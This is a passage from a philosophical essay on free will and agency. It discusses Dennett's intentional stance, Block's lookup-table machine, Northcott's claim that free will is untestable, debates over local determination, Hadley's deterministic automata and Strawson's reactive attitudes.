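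Brembs's evidence also doesn't support his claim that we would not exist if our brains could not choose differently under identical circumstances and with the same history. Evolution only requires that predators and rivals cannot predict an animal. A deterministic process too complicated for a snake to follow would protect a cockroach just as well as real chance. Brembs himself says it is not known whether the tiny disturbances that brains amplify are truly random, and that it doesn't matter for his purposes.

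### Has the subject changed?

To test for control, an observer compares what the woman does in different circumstances, such as when the bridge is open and when it is shut. Incompatibilists ask instead whether she could have turned left in the same circumstances, with the bridge open and the past and the laws of nature exactly as they were. If her actions are determined, she could not have, even if she would respond to every good reason, so they think compatibilists have replaced a hard question with an easier one. The paper *Compatibilist Libertarianism* makes this objection to List's position, arguing that he does not address the traditional problem.

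In a simplified version of Pereboom's argument, neuroscientists design a woman before birth so that her own reasoning will lead her to turn right. She has goals, she responds to reasons, and where she goes depends on her intentions. Pereboom thinks she is not responsible for the turn, and that the same is true of anyone whose actions are determined by the past and the laws of nature. Some compatibilists reply that the neuroscientists' plan makes her case different from ordinary determinism, and others that she is responsible despite the plan. Watching her respond to reasons would not settle who is right, because she would respond in the same way with or without the neuroscientists.

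Compatibilists can also reply that choice was always a matter of control. As List points out, courts treat a planned crime differently from harm done by a sleepwalker. If determinism is true, it is true of both the planner and the sleepwalker, so the judge cannot be relying on it to tell them apart. An incompatibilist can agree that the difference is real and still deny that either person was free.

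## The intentional stance

Anyone who tests for control assumes that the woman has goals and beliefs, although nobody can see them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to find out whether a system has them without looking inside it. The observer predicts what the system will do by treating it as a rational agent, then checks how often the predictions are right. Dennett called this the intentional stance. "Intentional" here covers beliefs, desires and any other states that are about something, not just deliberate actions.

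### Three ways to predict a chess program

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) explained the idea with a chess-playing computer. Suppose its opponent has carelessly left a rook where the computer can take it without losing a piece in return. She could try to predict the computer's next move in three ways.

From the physical stance, she would measure the electrical state of every component and use the laws of physics to calculate which move the machine will display. This would work in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation. The physical stance is more useful when something has gone wrong. For example, predicting that an unplugged computer won't make a move takes no calculation.

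From the design stance, she would ignore the electricity and read the program. If the program lists the legal moves, scores the position after each one and picks the move with the highest score, she can follow the same steps on paper and find that taking the rook scores highest. She has to assume the computer works as designed. People make the same assumption when they set an alarm clock without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

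From the intentional stance, she can predict the computer's move without knowing its wiring or its program. She treats the computer as trying to win and as having the information that the rook is undefended. Taking a free rook helps it to win, so she predicts that it will take the rook. She is now assuming that the machine works and also that its design is good enough to find sensible moves.

Each change of stance saves work but adds risk. If a bug makes a chess program overlook rooks at the edge of the board, someone can predict the blunder by reading the code, but not by asking what a good player would do. If a chip melts, only the physical stance helps. Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complicated for even their designers to predict from the code, so an opponent's best hope was to treat them much like human players.

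### The procedure

The procedure has four steps, as Dennett (1981) explains in *True Believers*:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will do whatever best serves those desires in the light of those beliefs.

For the second step, the observer starts by assuming that the system believes every relevant truth it has had a chance to learn. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a lie or a trick of the light. For the third, he attributes basic desires to the system, such as those for survival, food and comfort, and then desires for whatever it believes will help satisfy them. He also starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational and lowers his estimate when it makes mistakes.

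Suppose the neighbour sees the woman read a notice that the bridge will be shut on Monday. She now believes that it will be shut, she wants to get to work on time, and she knows the way round by the station. Without knowing anything about her brain, he can predict that she will go by the station on Monday.

The procedure often fails to single out one action. Dennett estimates that in a typical chess position, perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves have any merit, and the stance may not be enough to predict which of those will be played. A weak player facing a strong program will be even less able to predict the exact move, but she can be fairly sure that the program won't give away its queen for nothing and that it will win.

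### Beliefs as real patterns

Dennett argued in 1971 that whether the computer really has beliefs or only behaves as if it did makes no difference to predicting its moves. Its opponent will predict the same move whether she attributes "beliefs" or "stored information" to it, and she need not decide whether it is conscious or whether its workings are deterministic. In 1981 he went further and argued that any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way is a believer in the fullest sense. On that view, there is no further fact about whether the system really believes anything.

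In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) compared beliefs to centres of gravity. Engineers who calculate with centres of gravity get the right answers, even though nobody expects to find one by cutting a ball open. They don't need a theory of whether such points exist in some deeper sense.

To explain what makes a pattern real, Dennett printed six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. His program alternated ten black dots with ten white ones along each row, which produced five black bars. It also changed dots at random, from 1 per cent of them in the cleanest frame to 50 per cent in the noisiest.

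Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot. Sending the cleanest frame as "five black bars, except for these nine dots" takes far fewer. Ten bits are enough to give the position of any dot, so the exceptions take only 90 bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

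A real pattern can therefore contain many errors. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, a plain list of the exceptions would be longer than the frame, but the most efficient code would need only about 730 bits on average. If half are wrong, no code saves anything, and the bars have disappeared. Tyler Millhouse's noisy checkerboard images, which the website Geometry Matters reproduces, show the same effect in ordinary computer files. Each image takes 65 KB uncompressed. Compression reduces the cleanest to 1 KB but doesn't shrink the noisiest.

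In the same way, "she wants to be at work by nine and knows two routes" replaces a long list of the woman's movements. This description is wrong about a few mornings, such as the one when she turned back for her umbrella, but someone who bet on it and allowed for those errors would still make money. Astrology also finds elaborate patterns in people's lives, but nobody has got rich by betting on them, and Dennett uses this difference to distinguish the intentional stance from astrology.

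### The lectern and the thermostat

If successful prediction is enough for belief, too many things may count as having beliefs. Dennett raised this worry himself while lecturing at Oxford. The lectern in front of him could be treated as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Anyone who treats it this way will correctly predict that it will stay where it is.

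Dennett replied that the stance adds nothing in the lectern's case, because everyone already knew that the lectern would not move and he had chosen its beliefs and desires to fit. In *Get Real* (1994), he added that no single successful prediction counts for much. With a person, a few beliefs and desires yield many different predictions, most of which come true.

The thermostat is a harder case because it does something. We can say that it believes the room is too cold and wants it to be at 20 degrees, and so predict that it will switch on the boiler. Such predictions are correct, and they are useful to someone who knows nothing about thermostats. But an engineer can explain that a metal strip bends as it cools and closes a switch. This explanation covers everything the thermostat does, and it also lets the engineer predict what will happen if the strip rusts.

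In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a condition that explains the difference. Explaining behaviour by goals is justified when it unites a range of behaviour that no single mechanical explanation covers. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to different sights and smells, and no single chemical process accounts for all of this behaviour and nothing else. In each case, though, the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. The thermostat fails the condition because a single mechanism, the bending strip, explains everything it does.

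It is also doubtful that the thermostat's belief is about temperature. Dennett points out that the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different equipment. He then imagines giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold they are, enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes it harder to find another job the device could do without internal changes, and more reasonable to say that its beliefs are about heat and the particular room it heats.

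According to Dennett, real belief does not begin at any particular point in this series. For an observer, agency is therefore a matter of degree, usefully measured by how much the intentional stance adds to the best simple mechanical account. Some researchers have since put this comparison into mathematical form. The stance adds almost nothing for the thermostat but a great deal for the woman, who may change her route because of a notice, a thunderstorm or a text from a friend.

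### A machine that looks up its answers

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold a sensible conversation of a fixed length without doing any thinking. Its programmers have written out every sensible conversation of that length in advance. Whenever someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. The intentional stance would predict its replies as well as it predicts a person's. Block concluded that behaviour alone cannot show intelligence, since all the intelligence in this case belonged to the programmers.

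Dennett replies that it doesn't much matter when the thinking takes place. A ship's navigator who looks up a position in a book of tables is not acting mindlessly, because someone did the hard trigonometry before the voyage. If Oscar Wilde had lain awake at night composing witty answers to every remark he might hear, they would still have been his jokes. Chess programs use such tables for positions with seven or fewer pieces. Other programs calculated those tables by working backwards from the end of the game.

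This explains where the intelligence came from, but not whose it was. Wilde would have written the answers he later gave, whereas Block's machine would print answers that other people wrote. Dennett accepts that anyone who looked inside such a machine might be unsure who the intelligent agent was. That concession is serious here, because someone who asks whether the machine chose its reply wants to know whether the machine was the agent.

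An observer can often rule out a lookup table in practice because it would have to be too large. If there were only 1,000 sensible things to type at each turn, a table covering ten turns would need 10<sup>30</sup> entries. Dennett also claims that, in the actual world, only an intelligent agent will ever hold a convincing open-ended conversation. He has little interest in whether an exception is logically possible. He compares it to finding an object that attracts iron but lacks the internal structure of a magnet, and says physicists would then have more important things to worry about than what to call it.

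### A body under remote control

Christopher Peacocke's counterexample is a body that looks and acts like an ordinary person but has no brain. A computer on Mars controls all its movements by radio. Someone using the intentional stance can predict what the body will do, so the body seems to count as a believer, although it is only a puppet.

A defender of the stance can reply that the observer was wrong to treat the body as the whole system. The body and the computer together may be an agent even if the body alone is not. The distance between them should not matter, because if surgeons moved the woman's brain to a laboratory and connected it to her body by radio, she would still decide which way to walk. If the computer on Mars only looks up its answers, the case raises the same problem as Block's machine.

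If a Martian operator instead steers the body by radio for her own purposes, the intentional stance still works, but the goals it attributes to the body are the operator's. Someone who only watched the body might never discover this. He could test for it by jamming the signal, or by telling the operator something the body couldn't hear and seeing whether the body's behaviour changed. So predictive success can show that some agent's goals explain a movement without showing whose goals they are.

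### Whether agency depends on the observer

People use the intentional stance because they can't predict behaviour from physics. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from the motions of particles. To them, a person would be no more mysterious than a thermostat is to an engineer. If people count as agents only for observers who need the intentional stance, agency seems to depend on how clever the observer is.

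Dennett answers that an observer is free to adopt the stance or not, but how well the stance would work is an objective fact. Suppose a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors. The Martians could predict exactly how his fingers would move on the telephone. But countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have had the same effect on the market. If the Martians failed to see that all of these were ways of ordering 500 shares, they would miss a real pattern.

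He also imagines a human and a Martian competing to predict what will happen after a phone call. A woman answers the phone and says, "Oh, hello dear. You're coming home early?" She repeats the caller's news that he is bringing his boss to dinner, and asks him to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian can make the same prediction only by tracking a vast number of particles, including those involved when the driver brakes to avoid a crash five miles away. The human's success would look like magic to the Martian.

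This is a good answer to the charge that agents exist only in the observer's mind. It is less helpful when two observers find different patterns in the same person. *Real Patterns* describes two such observers, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently but predict her behaviour equally well over the years. They make different mistakes, and they disagree about whether she will take her own life. If she does, Brown was right on that occasion, but Jones can still treat his wrong prediction as one of the errors he expected to make, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order the steak or the lobster. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs.

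If he is right, observers could agree that Ella is an agent and disagree about whether a particular action came from her desires or was noise. More observations of the same kind might never settle the disagreement. They could look at what was happening in her brain just before she acted, but that would mean switching from the intentional stance to another one.

### Whether the stance could ever fail

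The behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who wanted a psychology without beliefs or desires, suspected that explanations of this kind are empty because they can be made to fit anything. If the woman walks up to the bridge on Monday and finds it shut, the neighbour can say that she forgot the notice or that she wanted to look at the building works. Evidence about someone's beliefs always depends on assumptions about their desires, and vice versa. We can infer that a man under a tree believes it is raining if we assume he wants to stay dry, and that he wants to stay dry if we assume he believes the tree will shelter him. An observer who can adjust both the beliefs and the desires after the event resembles the person in Popper's example who explains every generous act as selfish.

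Dennett replies with predictions that could fail. He bets that more than 900 of 1,000 American mathematicians would answer 35 if asked what seven times five is. He also imagines a mouse that has learned to take four steps forward and press a bar with its nose to get food. Moving the bar an inch further away would test two explanations of this behaviour. If the mouse has learned a sequence of bodily movements, it should jab at the empty air, but if it wants the food and believes that the bar provides it, it should take a fifth step.

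But the bet on the mathematicians would be just as safe with any Martians who could understand the question. It relies on them being able to do sums and wanting to get them right, and winning it would reveal nothing about how their brains do sums. Dennett accepts this and calls intentional theory "vacuous as psychology" because it assumes rationality without explaining it. He describes each use of the stance as a loan of intelligence, because a theory of how the system works must eventually explain the intelligence that the stance takes for granted.

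Treating a system as rational is a policy, so no observation can falsify it, though an observer can drop it when it stops being useful. A claim about what a particular system believes and wants can be tested if the observer predicts what the system will do before seeing it act. If the predictions keep failing and the observer's excuses grow more elaborate, there are good grounds for giving up the claim. The observer should also try unfamiliar situations, since even an insect such as the digger wasp can look purposeful until someone interrupts its routine.

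### A definition of agency or evidence for it

Dennett holds that being a believer is nothing more than being predictable from the intentional stance. List is more cautious and treats successful prediction from that stance only as evidence of agency. He compares it to a driving licence, which indicates that someone can drive but is not the ability itself, and some people have one without the other.

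The two uses lead to different conclusions about Block's machine. If success defines agency, the machine is an agent once it has passed every test, and finding a lookup table inside it cannot show otherwise. If success is evidence of agency, the table is evidence too, and it may outweigh the conversation. The same applies to finding a radio receiver inside a body that seemed to be acting for itself.

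The gap is smaller in practice than it sounds. Dennett agrees that a brain full of sawdust could not sustain beliefs, and he expects that anything with rich enough behaviour will turn out to be suitably complicated inside. But treating success as evidence is the better policy for someone who wants to know whether a system chose what it did, because they can then combine the system's behaviour with what they know about its mechanism and history, both of which matter in Fischer and Ravizza's account of control.

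### What the stance leaves open about free choice

The stance works equally well whether or not a system is deterministic. Dennett illustrates this with the Game of Life, in which every square of a grid is either on or off and a single rule fixes what happens next. A square with exactly three of its eight neighbours on will be on at the next step, a square with exactly two stays as it is, and any other square goes off. Nothing is hidden or left to chance. Yet a large enough pattern could work as a computer and play chess. An observer could predict its next move by following trillions of squares through hundreds of thousands of steps, or by asking what a good player would do.

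Suppose two chess programs each have to choose between two equally good moves. One breaks the tie with a fixed rule and the other with the undetermined decay of a radium atom. From the intentional stance, we would predict the same thing of both, that the program will make one of the two good moves. Likewise, if the woman is torn between two routes, the stance doesn't reveal whether anything determined the one she takes. A libertarian therefore can't learn whether her choice was undetermined from how well the neighbour predicts her in this way.

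The stance is more informative about control, but it doesn't settle that either. Agency is only the first of List's three conditions for free will, and an agent can act on a desire it couldn't resist. Suppose an observer predicts that the man with the washing compulsion will stop when he sees that his hands are clean, but he carries on. The observer can then attribute to him a desire to wash whatever the state of his hands, and will predict his behaviour very well from then on. Those predictions are good evidence that the desire explains the washing, but they would be just as accurate if he had tried for years to stop, so they don't show whether he can resist the desire.

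## The view that free will cannot be tested

In his 2019 paper *Free will is not a testable hypothesis*, Northcott starts with free will as libertarians understand it. On his rough definition, a person has free will if she can influence the world independently of earlier physical causes and controls her actions in a way that distinguishes them from random behaviour. He considers only evidence that an outside investigator could gather, such as brain recordings, so a person's own feeling of being free doesn't count.

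His argument has five steps:

1. To verify free will, investigators would have to show that earlier physical causes did not fully determine some decision.
2. They could show this only if they had a complete causal account of the brain, which they will not have in the near future.
3. To falsify free will, they would have to predict people's decisions perfectly, or very nearly so, from earlier brain activity.
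4. They will probably never be able to do that.
5. So free will is neither verifiable nor falsifiable now, and it may never be.

### Why nobody can verify it

Suppose the woman turns left at the church for once. Her turn had physical causes, since nerve impulses had to reach her legs, and her brain was active before she decided, as any conscious brain is. Any action would have physical causes like these, so investigators would have to find the brain events that make up her decision and show that nothing earlier fully determined them. Earlier events could still have made the left turn more likely, as long as they didn't make it certain.

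Neuroscientists cannot yet fully explain many decisions, but that is not enough to establish free will. *Predictable or Not?*, a report on two experiments about risky choices, treats the finding that choices may not be completely predictable as a sign that free will may exist. Northcott would reject that inference. Investigators would need to show that the choices have no further cause, not just that they haven't found one.

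Scientists can sometimes show that something is not a cause. They compared children who received the MMR vaccine with children who never did to find out whether it causes autism. They can seal a radioactive atom in a box to find out whether something outside the atom makes it decay. Both methods remove the suspected cause. But the suspected causes of a decision are earlier events in the same brain, and people with no brain activity could not serve as a control group because they would not make any decisions.

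That is why Northcott thinks investigators would need to explain every event in the brain at the level of neurons and then find that some decisions still lacked a sufficient cause. Even then, a sceptic could say that those decisions happened by chance, as O'Connor and Clarke conceded about agent causes.

### Why nobody can falsify it

Neuroprediction means predicting what someone will do from brain activity recorded before they report deciding. If the predictions are sometimes wrong, a libertarian can say that the person's free decision made the difference. According to Northcott, only perfect neuroprediction would rule this out.

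Some philosophers doubt that even perfect prediction would disprove free will. If everyone always did their duty, someone who knew their duties could predict everything they did, though they might still be acting freely. Mele points out that if the brain activity that predicts a decision comes only just before the person reports deciding, it may be the first part of the decision, which she becomes aware of halfway through. Northcott sets these doubts aside because they would only make free will harder to falsify.

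Northcott has two reasons for thinking that perfect neuroprediction is out of reach. The first is that successful models of the brain are probabilistic. Neurons fire at apparently random moments, so neuroscientists usually work with average firing rates. Models of how monkeys decide are probabilistic too, even though researchers can put electrodes deeper into monkeys' brains than into people's. He sees no trend towards deterministic models.

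The second reason is that the brain may be chaotic, like a billiard table, where each bounce magnifies tiny differences in the ball's direction. To predict a chaotic brain perfectly, investigators would need impossibly precise measurements of its starting state. Nobody knows whether the parts of the brain involved in decisions are chaotic, but Northcott thinks it would be an act of faith to assume they are not.

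Even if perfect prediction is impossible, it does not follow that some decisions are undetermined. A chaotic brain can be fully determined yet unpredictable, and a probabilistic model may leave out some of the causes. So these obstacles to falsifying free will do not verify it.

Northcott's forecast could be wrong, since it extends the record of a young science into the distant future. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson agrees that predicting choices slightly better than chance has no bearing on free will. But he thinks neuroscience might someday show that the brain is physically predictable, and that this would completely change the debate.

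### Testing a hypothesis along with other beliefs

Northcott also needs to say what "testable" means, because a hypothesis makes predictions only when combined with auxiliary assumptions, which are background beliefs about such things as the instruments and the surroundings. If a prediction fails, one of those assumptions may be wrong. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in the early twentieth century, and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended it to all knowledge.

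The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates this with two planets. Newton's theory gave the wrong orbit for Uranus. Astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also failed to fit, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun. But Vulcan did not exist. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's general relativity later replaced it.

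Quine concluded that people can keep any belief, whatever they observe, if they change enough of their other beliefs. In that sense any belief is open to revision, so it means very little to call free will "testable in principle". Northcott therefore asks whether obtainable evidence could settle the dispute for the actual disputants, given what they already believe. Usually it can do so only if the auxiliary assumptions they disagree about can be tested separately, as astronomers could test for the hypothetical planet Vulcan by looking through a telescope.

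Northcott thinks the free will debate fails this condition. The two sides agree about what would prove or refute free will, but disagree about what to believe in the meantime. Believers think they can go on believing until someone refutes free will, and sceptics think they can go on doubting until someone proves it. Each side's attitude depends on deeper commitments that no experiment can settle, such as whether everything has a natural explanation and how much weight to give outside observation compared with a person's own experience.

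He also thinks that 80 or 90 per cent accuracy would change few minds, while something close to 99 per cent might change many. But he considers that level almost as unattainable as perfect accuracy. So the evidence that scientists can get is too weak to change anyone's basic view.

Free will as compatibilists understand it is much easier to test. For example, it is often easy to find out whether someone acted under coercion. But no experiment can show whether compatibilists are right about what freedom requires, so Northcott concludes that free will as a whole cannot be tested.

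This conclusion is too broad by his own standard. If testability depends on what the two sides already believe, two compatibilists who disagree about whether the woman acted freely can have a testable dispute, because they agree about what freedom requires. His argument applies when at least one side is an incompatibilist.

### Does the argument demand too much?

Scientists don't usually require proof that something never happens. No study could rule out that a vaccine harms one child in a billion, but a large study can show that any such harm is very rare. Similarly, no run of correct predictions could show that decisions never go against prediction, but a long run could suggest that they rarely do. If each decision had a 1 per cent chance of going against the prediction, investigators would get 300 predictions right in a row only about 5 per cent of the time, so a run that long would be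 good evidence that the chance was lower than 1 per cent.

Northcott can accept this, since he allows that 99 per cent might be enough. But some libertarian hypotheses could be refuted with much lower accuracy. If torn decisions are wholly undetermined in Balaguer's sense, with even odds and no hidden influence, nobody should be able to predict them from earlier brain activity much more than half the time. If investigators correctly predicted 80 out of 100, the probability of doing so well by luck would be less than one in a billion, and they would have shown that most or all of those decisions were not wholly undetermined.

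Experimenters have mostly studied arbitrary choices, such as which of two buttons to press, and hardly anyone feels torn about those. If an experiment showed that some torn decisions were at least partly determined, Balaguer could still say that those decisions were also partly undetermined, or that other torn decisions were wholly undetermined.

Evidence can also change how likely a hypothesis is without proving or disproving it. A post on the economics site Econlib accuses free will researchers of playing "Heads I win, tails I break even", because no result would lead them to announce that they had confirmed free will. By the rules of probability, if one result of an experiment would make free will less likely, the opposite result must make it more likely.

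That is correct, but the two changes can be very different in size. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that all decisions are determined and that many are not. She gives neuroscientists a 10 per cent chance of reaching 99 per cent accuracy this century if all decisions are determined, and no chance otherwise. If they succeed, she should conclude that all decisions are determined. If they fail, her probability that many are undetermined should rise only from 50 to about 53 per cent. Her probability that people have free will should rise by even less, since an undetermined decision may be due to chance. These figures fit Northcott's claim, which is only that neither side's confidence will change much.

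Another weakness of his standard is that stubborn people can make a question seem untestable. Some parents believe that the MMR vaccine causes autism no matter how many studies they see, but the claim is still testable. The philosopher Larry Laudan similarly objected to Quine that being able to keep a belief despite any evidence doesn't show that keeping it is reasonable. Northcott therefore needs to show that both sides of the free will debate can reasonably keep their views. He says that defenders of agent causation are not clearly irrational to reject Pereboom's coincidence argument, but he doesn't say when such resistance would become unreasonable.

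Northcott claims only that free will is untestable in practice, and he leaves open whether it will always be. *Methodological determinism and the free will hypothesis* goes further, calling the claim that free will determines behaviour unfalsifiable and therefore metaphysical rather than scientific. Northcott's arguments don't support that conclusion, because they depend on the difficulty of studying brains.

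### Could neuroscience refute libertarianism?

A few years before Northcott's paper, three philosophers debated whether neuroscience could refute libertarianism even in principle. Fischborn (2016), in *Libet-Style Experiments, Neuroscience, and Libertarian Free Will*, argued that neuroscience could do this without showing that the whole universe is deterministic. Suppose neuroscientists discovered that whenever a certain pattern of activity occurs in anyone's brain, that person decides to press a particular button. Once the pattern had occurred, the person could not have chosen otherwise, even if chance events were happening elsewhere in the universe. Fischborn calls a law of this kind a statement of local determination.

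One such law would not refute libertarianism. Some libertarians, such as Roderick Chisholm, hold that an action is free only if the person could have chosen otherwise, so they would have to accept that these button presses were not free. Kane could accept the law and say only that the presses were not self-forming actions. Fischborn therefore adds a more general claim, that before every choice there is some type of brain event that always leads to that choice. If this is true, there are no self-forming actions, and Kane's theory is false too.

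By Popper's standard, a single law is falsifiable, because one person who had the pattern but didn't decide to press the button would refute it. The general claim is not falsifiable, for the same reason that "every occurrence has a cause" is not. Investigators could still support it by finding more laws.

Fischborn accepts that nobody has found a link without exceptions between a brain pattern and a decision. If a brain pattern precedes a decision to press the right-hand button only 60 per cent of the time, the other 40 per cent are exceptions. Investigators would also have to look for cases in which the pattern occurs and the decision doesn't follow. Fischborn mentions a proposal by the neuroscientist John-Dylan Haynes to build a machine that predicts decisions as people make them, so that experimenters could ask people to change their minds.

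*"Local determination", even if we could find it, does not challenge free will* (Roskies and Nahmias, 2016) makes two main objections. The first is that the best-known arguments for incompatibilism rely on determinism throughout the universe. The consequence argument starts from the remote past, which nobody controls. If a chance event since then affected what the woman did today, the remote past and the laws of nature did not entail her action, even if her brain is deterministic. The argument is also less convincing if it starts from a few seconds ago. A volunteer may well have had some control over the brain activity that led her to press a button, because she agreed to take part in the experiment.

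The second objection is that neuroscientists are very unlikely to find laws of this kind. The same decision may involve different patterns of activity in different brains, or in one brain at different times. Part of what determines a decision may also lie outside the brain, such as the text on a writer's screen as she chooses her next word. Neuroscientists might discover that one neuron always fires after three others do, but no human decision involves so few neurons. Each neuron has about 10,000 connections to others, and a pattern complex enough to determine a decision would probably never occur twice.

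In his reply, *Neuroscience and the possibility of locally determined choices* (2017), Fischborn agreed that such laws are unlikely. He meant only that neuroscience could find them if they exist, just as physics could show that time travel is possible if it is, whereas sociology could do neither. He also said he was only asking whether the conditions some libertarians set for free will are ever met, not defending incompatibilism.

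Fischborn is right about the first objection. If all decisions are determined when people make them, Kane's theory is false, whatever argument led him to it. But Fischborn's reply to the second objection is weaker. If each pattern that determines a decision occurs only once, neuroscientists would have no repeated cases from which to establish a law, even if every decision were determined.

László Bernáth, in *Why Libet-Style Experiments Cannot Refute All Forms of Libertarianism*, points out that whether such experiments can refute a libertarian theory depends on which decisions it holds to be undetermined. According to Bernáth, most libertarians treat all ordinary decisions alike. If investigators could perfectly predict, seven seconds before people were aware of deciding, which button they would press, that would be strong evidence against these theories. Other libertarians say that only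 hard decisions are undetermined, so experimenters would have to study people with strong reasons on both sides.

Some say that only decisions made under moral temptation are free in this way, and Bernáth thinks no experiment of this kind could properly test their view. One practical problem is that these experiments require people to make the same type of decision many times, and a serious temptation, such as to betray a friend, can't be repeated that often in a laboratory. Laura Ekstrom's theory is even harder to refute, because she allows the undetermined step to come earlier, when a person decides what is good. Even perfect predictions of what people do would therefore not rule out her theory.

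A libertarian may have good reasons to adopt one of these narrower theories from the start, but it is different if she adopts it only after successful predictions have refuted a broader one. *Intelligent Design, Testability, and Heuristics* (Lutz, 2025) argues that creationism is either disconfirmed or, if its defenders protect it by changing other theories, untestable. Likewise, a libertarian who responds to every successful prediction by saying that the free decision must have happened somewhere else makes her claim untestable, however good neuroscience becomes.

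## The view that the question is badly posed

Northcott thinks there is a fact about whether the woman's choice was undetermined, but that investigators cannot find it out. Others think it is a mistake to ask whether she chose her route or only ran through a mechanical process, either because she could have done both or because nothing depends on the answer. If they are right, investigators don't need a test to settle the question.

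The claim that the question is badly posed needs its own argument, because a question can be unanswerable without being confused. Nobody will ever know how many hairs Luther had on his head when he refused to recant, but the question is clear. To show that a question is badly posed, one has to find a confusion in it or show that people can settle everything they care about without answering it.

### A machine that drinks tea

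In *A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon*, the physicist Mark Hadley imagines a fairground automaton that pours a cup of tea when someone puts in a coin. It then drinks the tea or leaves it on the table, depending on the position of a lever inside a closed box.

With two wheels moving the lever, the machine could drink after every second coin and every seventh, but not after every fourteenth. It would drink after coins 2, 4, 6, 7, 8, 10 and 12, then not again until coin 16. A patient visitor could work out the rule. But ten wheels with ten positions each have ten billion arrangements, and at one coin a second it would take more than 300 years to go through them all. The visitor would see no pattern, though an engineer who could see the wheels could predict when the machine would drink.

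Now suppose that an undetermined quantum event moves the lever instead. Hadley points out that someone could record the results and cut a wheel with teeth in the matching places. A second machine with this wheel would produce exactly the same record by clockwork. He concludes that no conceivable test could distinguish the decisions of an undetermined agent from those of a complicated automaton. (Experiments on widely separated pairs of particles can rule out some hidden mechanisms, but he sees no sign that brains meet the conditions for them.)

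The argument works as long as the box stays closed. Anyone who opened it and found the wheel would know that the second machine was deterministic. Nobody can yet do the same with a brain, but this practical obstacle, which Northcott describes, doesn't make a test inconceivable.

Hadley's more distinctive claim is that when people say they could have done otherwise, they mean they might have acted differently on another day, in another mood or if someone had prompted them. They aren't talking about a world with every atom in the same place. In his view, philosophers confused this everyday idea with indeterminism in physics because people describe both in similar words, and so created a problem nobody could solve.

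Whether people mean only this is an empirical question, and some evidence suggests they mean more. Hadley cites a 2010 survey by Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues to show that belief in free will crosses cultures. But most of their participants in the United States, Hong Kong, India and Colombia also said that our universe is not deterministic, and that people in a deterministic universe would not be morally responsible. Answers to such questions vary with the wording, but many people seem to think that determinism matters.

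### The alien visitor

Hadley also thinks prejudice distorts our judgements about who has free will. We assume that the pickpocket in the crowd has it and the automaton at the fair doesn't. To remove this prejudice, he imagines that a rocket lands and a figure in a spacesuit steps out. The figure might be an agent like us or a robot programmed by an advanced civilisation. He requires any proposed test of free will to work on this visitor.

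Anyone who says that free will requires indeterminism has to explain what they would look for in a visitor that could be either an agent like us or a robot. Asking the visitor whether it has free will won't help, since a programmer could easily make a robot say yes. Unpredictability isn't a good test either, because a Geiger counter would pass. Dennett's intentional stance might predict the visitor's behaviour equally well in both cases.

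Hadley's own test is to challenge the visitor to do something rare and pointless. A right-handed person almost always signs her name with her right hand, but she may use her left if someone challenges her to. Similarly, the visitor might agree to hold its hand near a flame when challenged. It passes the test if challenges repeatedly change its behaviour.

Hadley then describes a deterministic program that would pass. It decides whether to take a second biscuit by weighing goals such as satisfying its hunger and not looking greedy. Hadley adds a goal he calls independence, which the program satisfies by responding to challenges. If someone asks whether it had to take the biscuit, this goal then counts in favour of leaving the next one. A version that could challenge itself and remember the results would correctly report that it could do otherwise when challenged. Hadley predicts that audiences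 will attribute free will to cartoon characters that behave like this, which experimenters could check. He also suggests that people once attributed choices to the weather because storms sometimes ended after people prayed.

The program shows how a deterministic system could come to believe that its options are open, but it also undermines the test. Hadley wrote in The Conversation that he would take the visitor's hand near the flame as evidence of free will because no robot would be programmed to do that. His own program is designed to do that sort of thing, so the test cannot distinguish a free agent from an automaton. He can defend it only by saying, as he does elsewhere, that some automata would have free will.

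Even then, the test seems to measure the wrong thing, because responding to dares is only a small part of responding to reasons. A toy that did the opposite of whatever a child told it to do would pass. Luther would fail if his challengers kept asking him to recant, even though he refused because of his values.

### Resentment and determinism

P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1963) starts with how people treat one another. It hurts just as much if someone treads on your hand by accident as if he does it out of contempt, but you will resent only the contempt. Resentment, gratitude and forgiveness are responses to the good or ill will that people show. Strawson calls them reactive attitudes and thinks our ideas of blame and responsibility grow out of them.

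People give up resentment for two kinds of reason, which philosophers now call excuses and exemptions. With an excuse, such as "I didn't see you" or "somebody pushed me", we still regard the person as responsible in general, but not for this injury. An exemption applies when we don't regard the person as responsible in general, as with a small child or someone with severe delusions. We then tend to think about how to manage, train or treat him. Strawson calls this the objective attitude. He says we can fight someone we regard this way, but we can't quarrel with him.

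Strawson argues that determinism gives nobody an excuse or an exemption. It doesn't imply that everyone who causes harm was ignorant or was pushed, or that everyone is deluded or a child, and he adds that abnormality could not be universal. When we exempt a small child, we aren't judging that her behaviour is determined and an adult's is not. He thinks it would be absurd to describe growing up as a gradual move from determined to undetermined behaviour.

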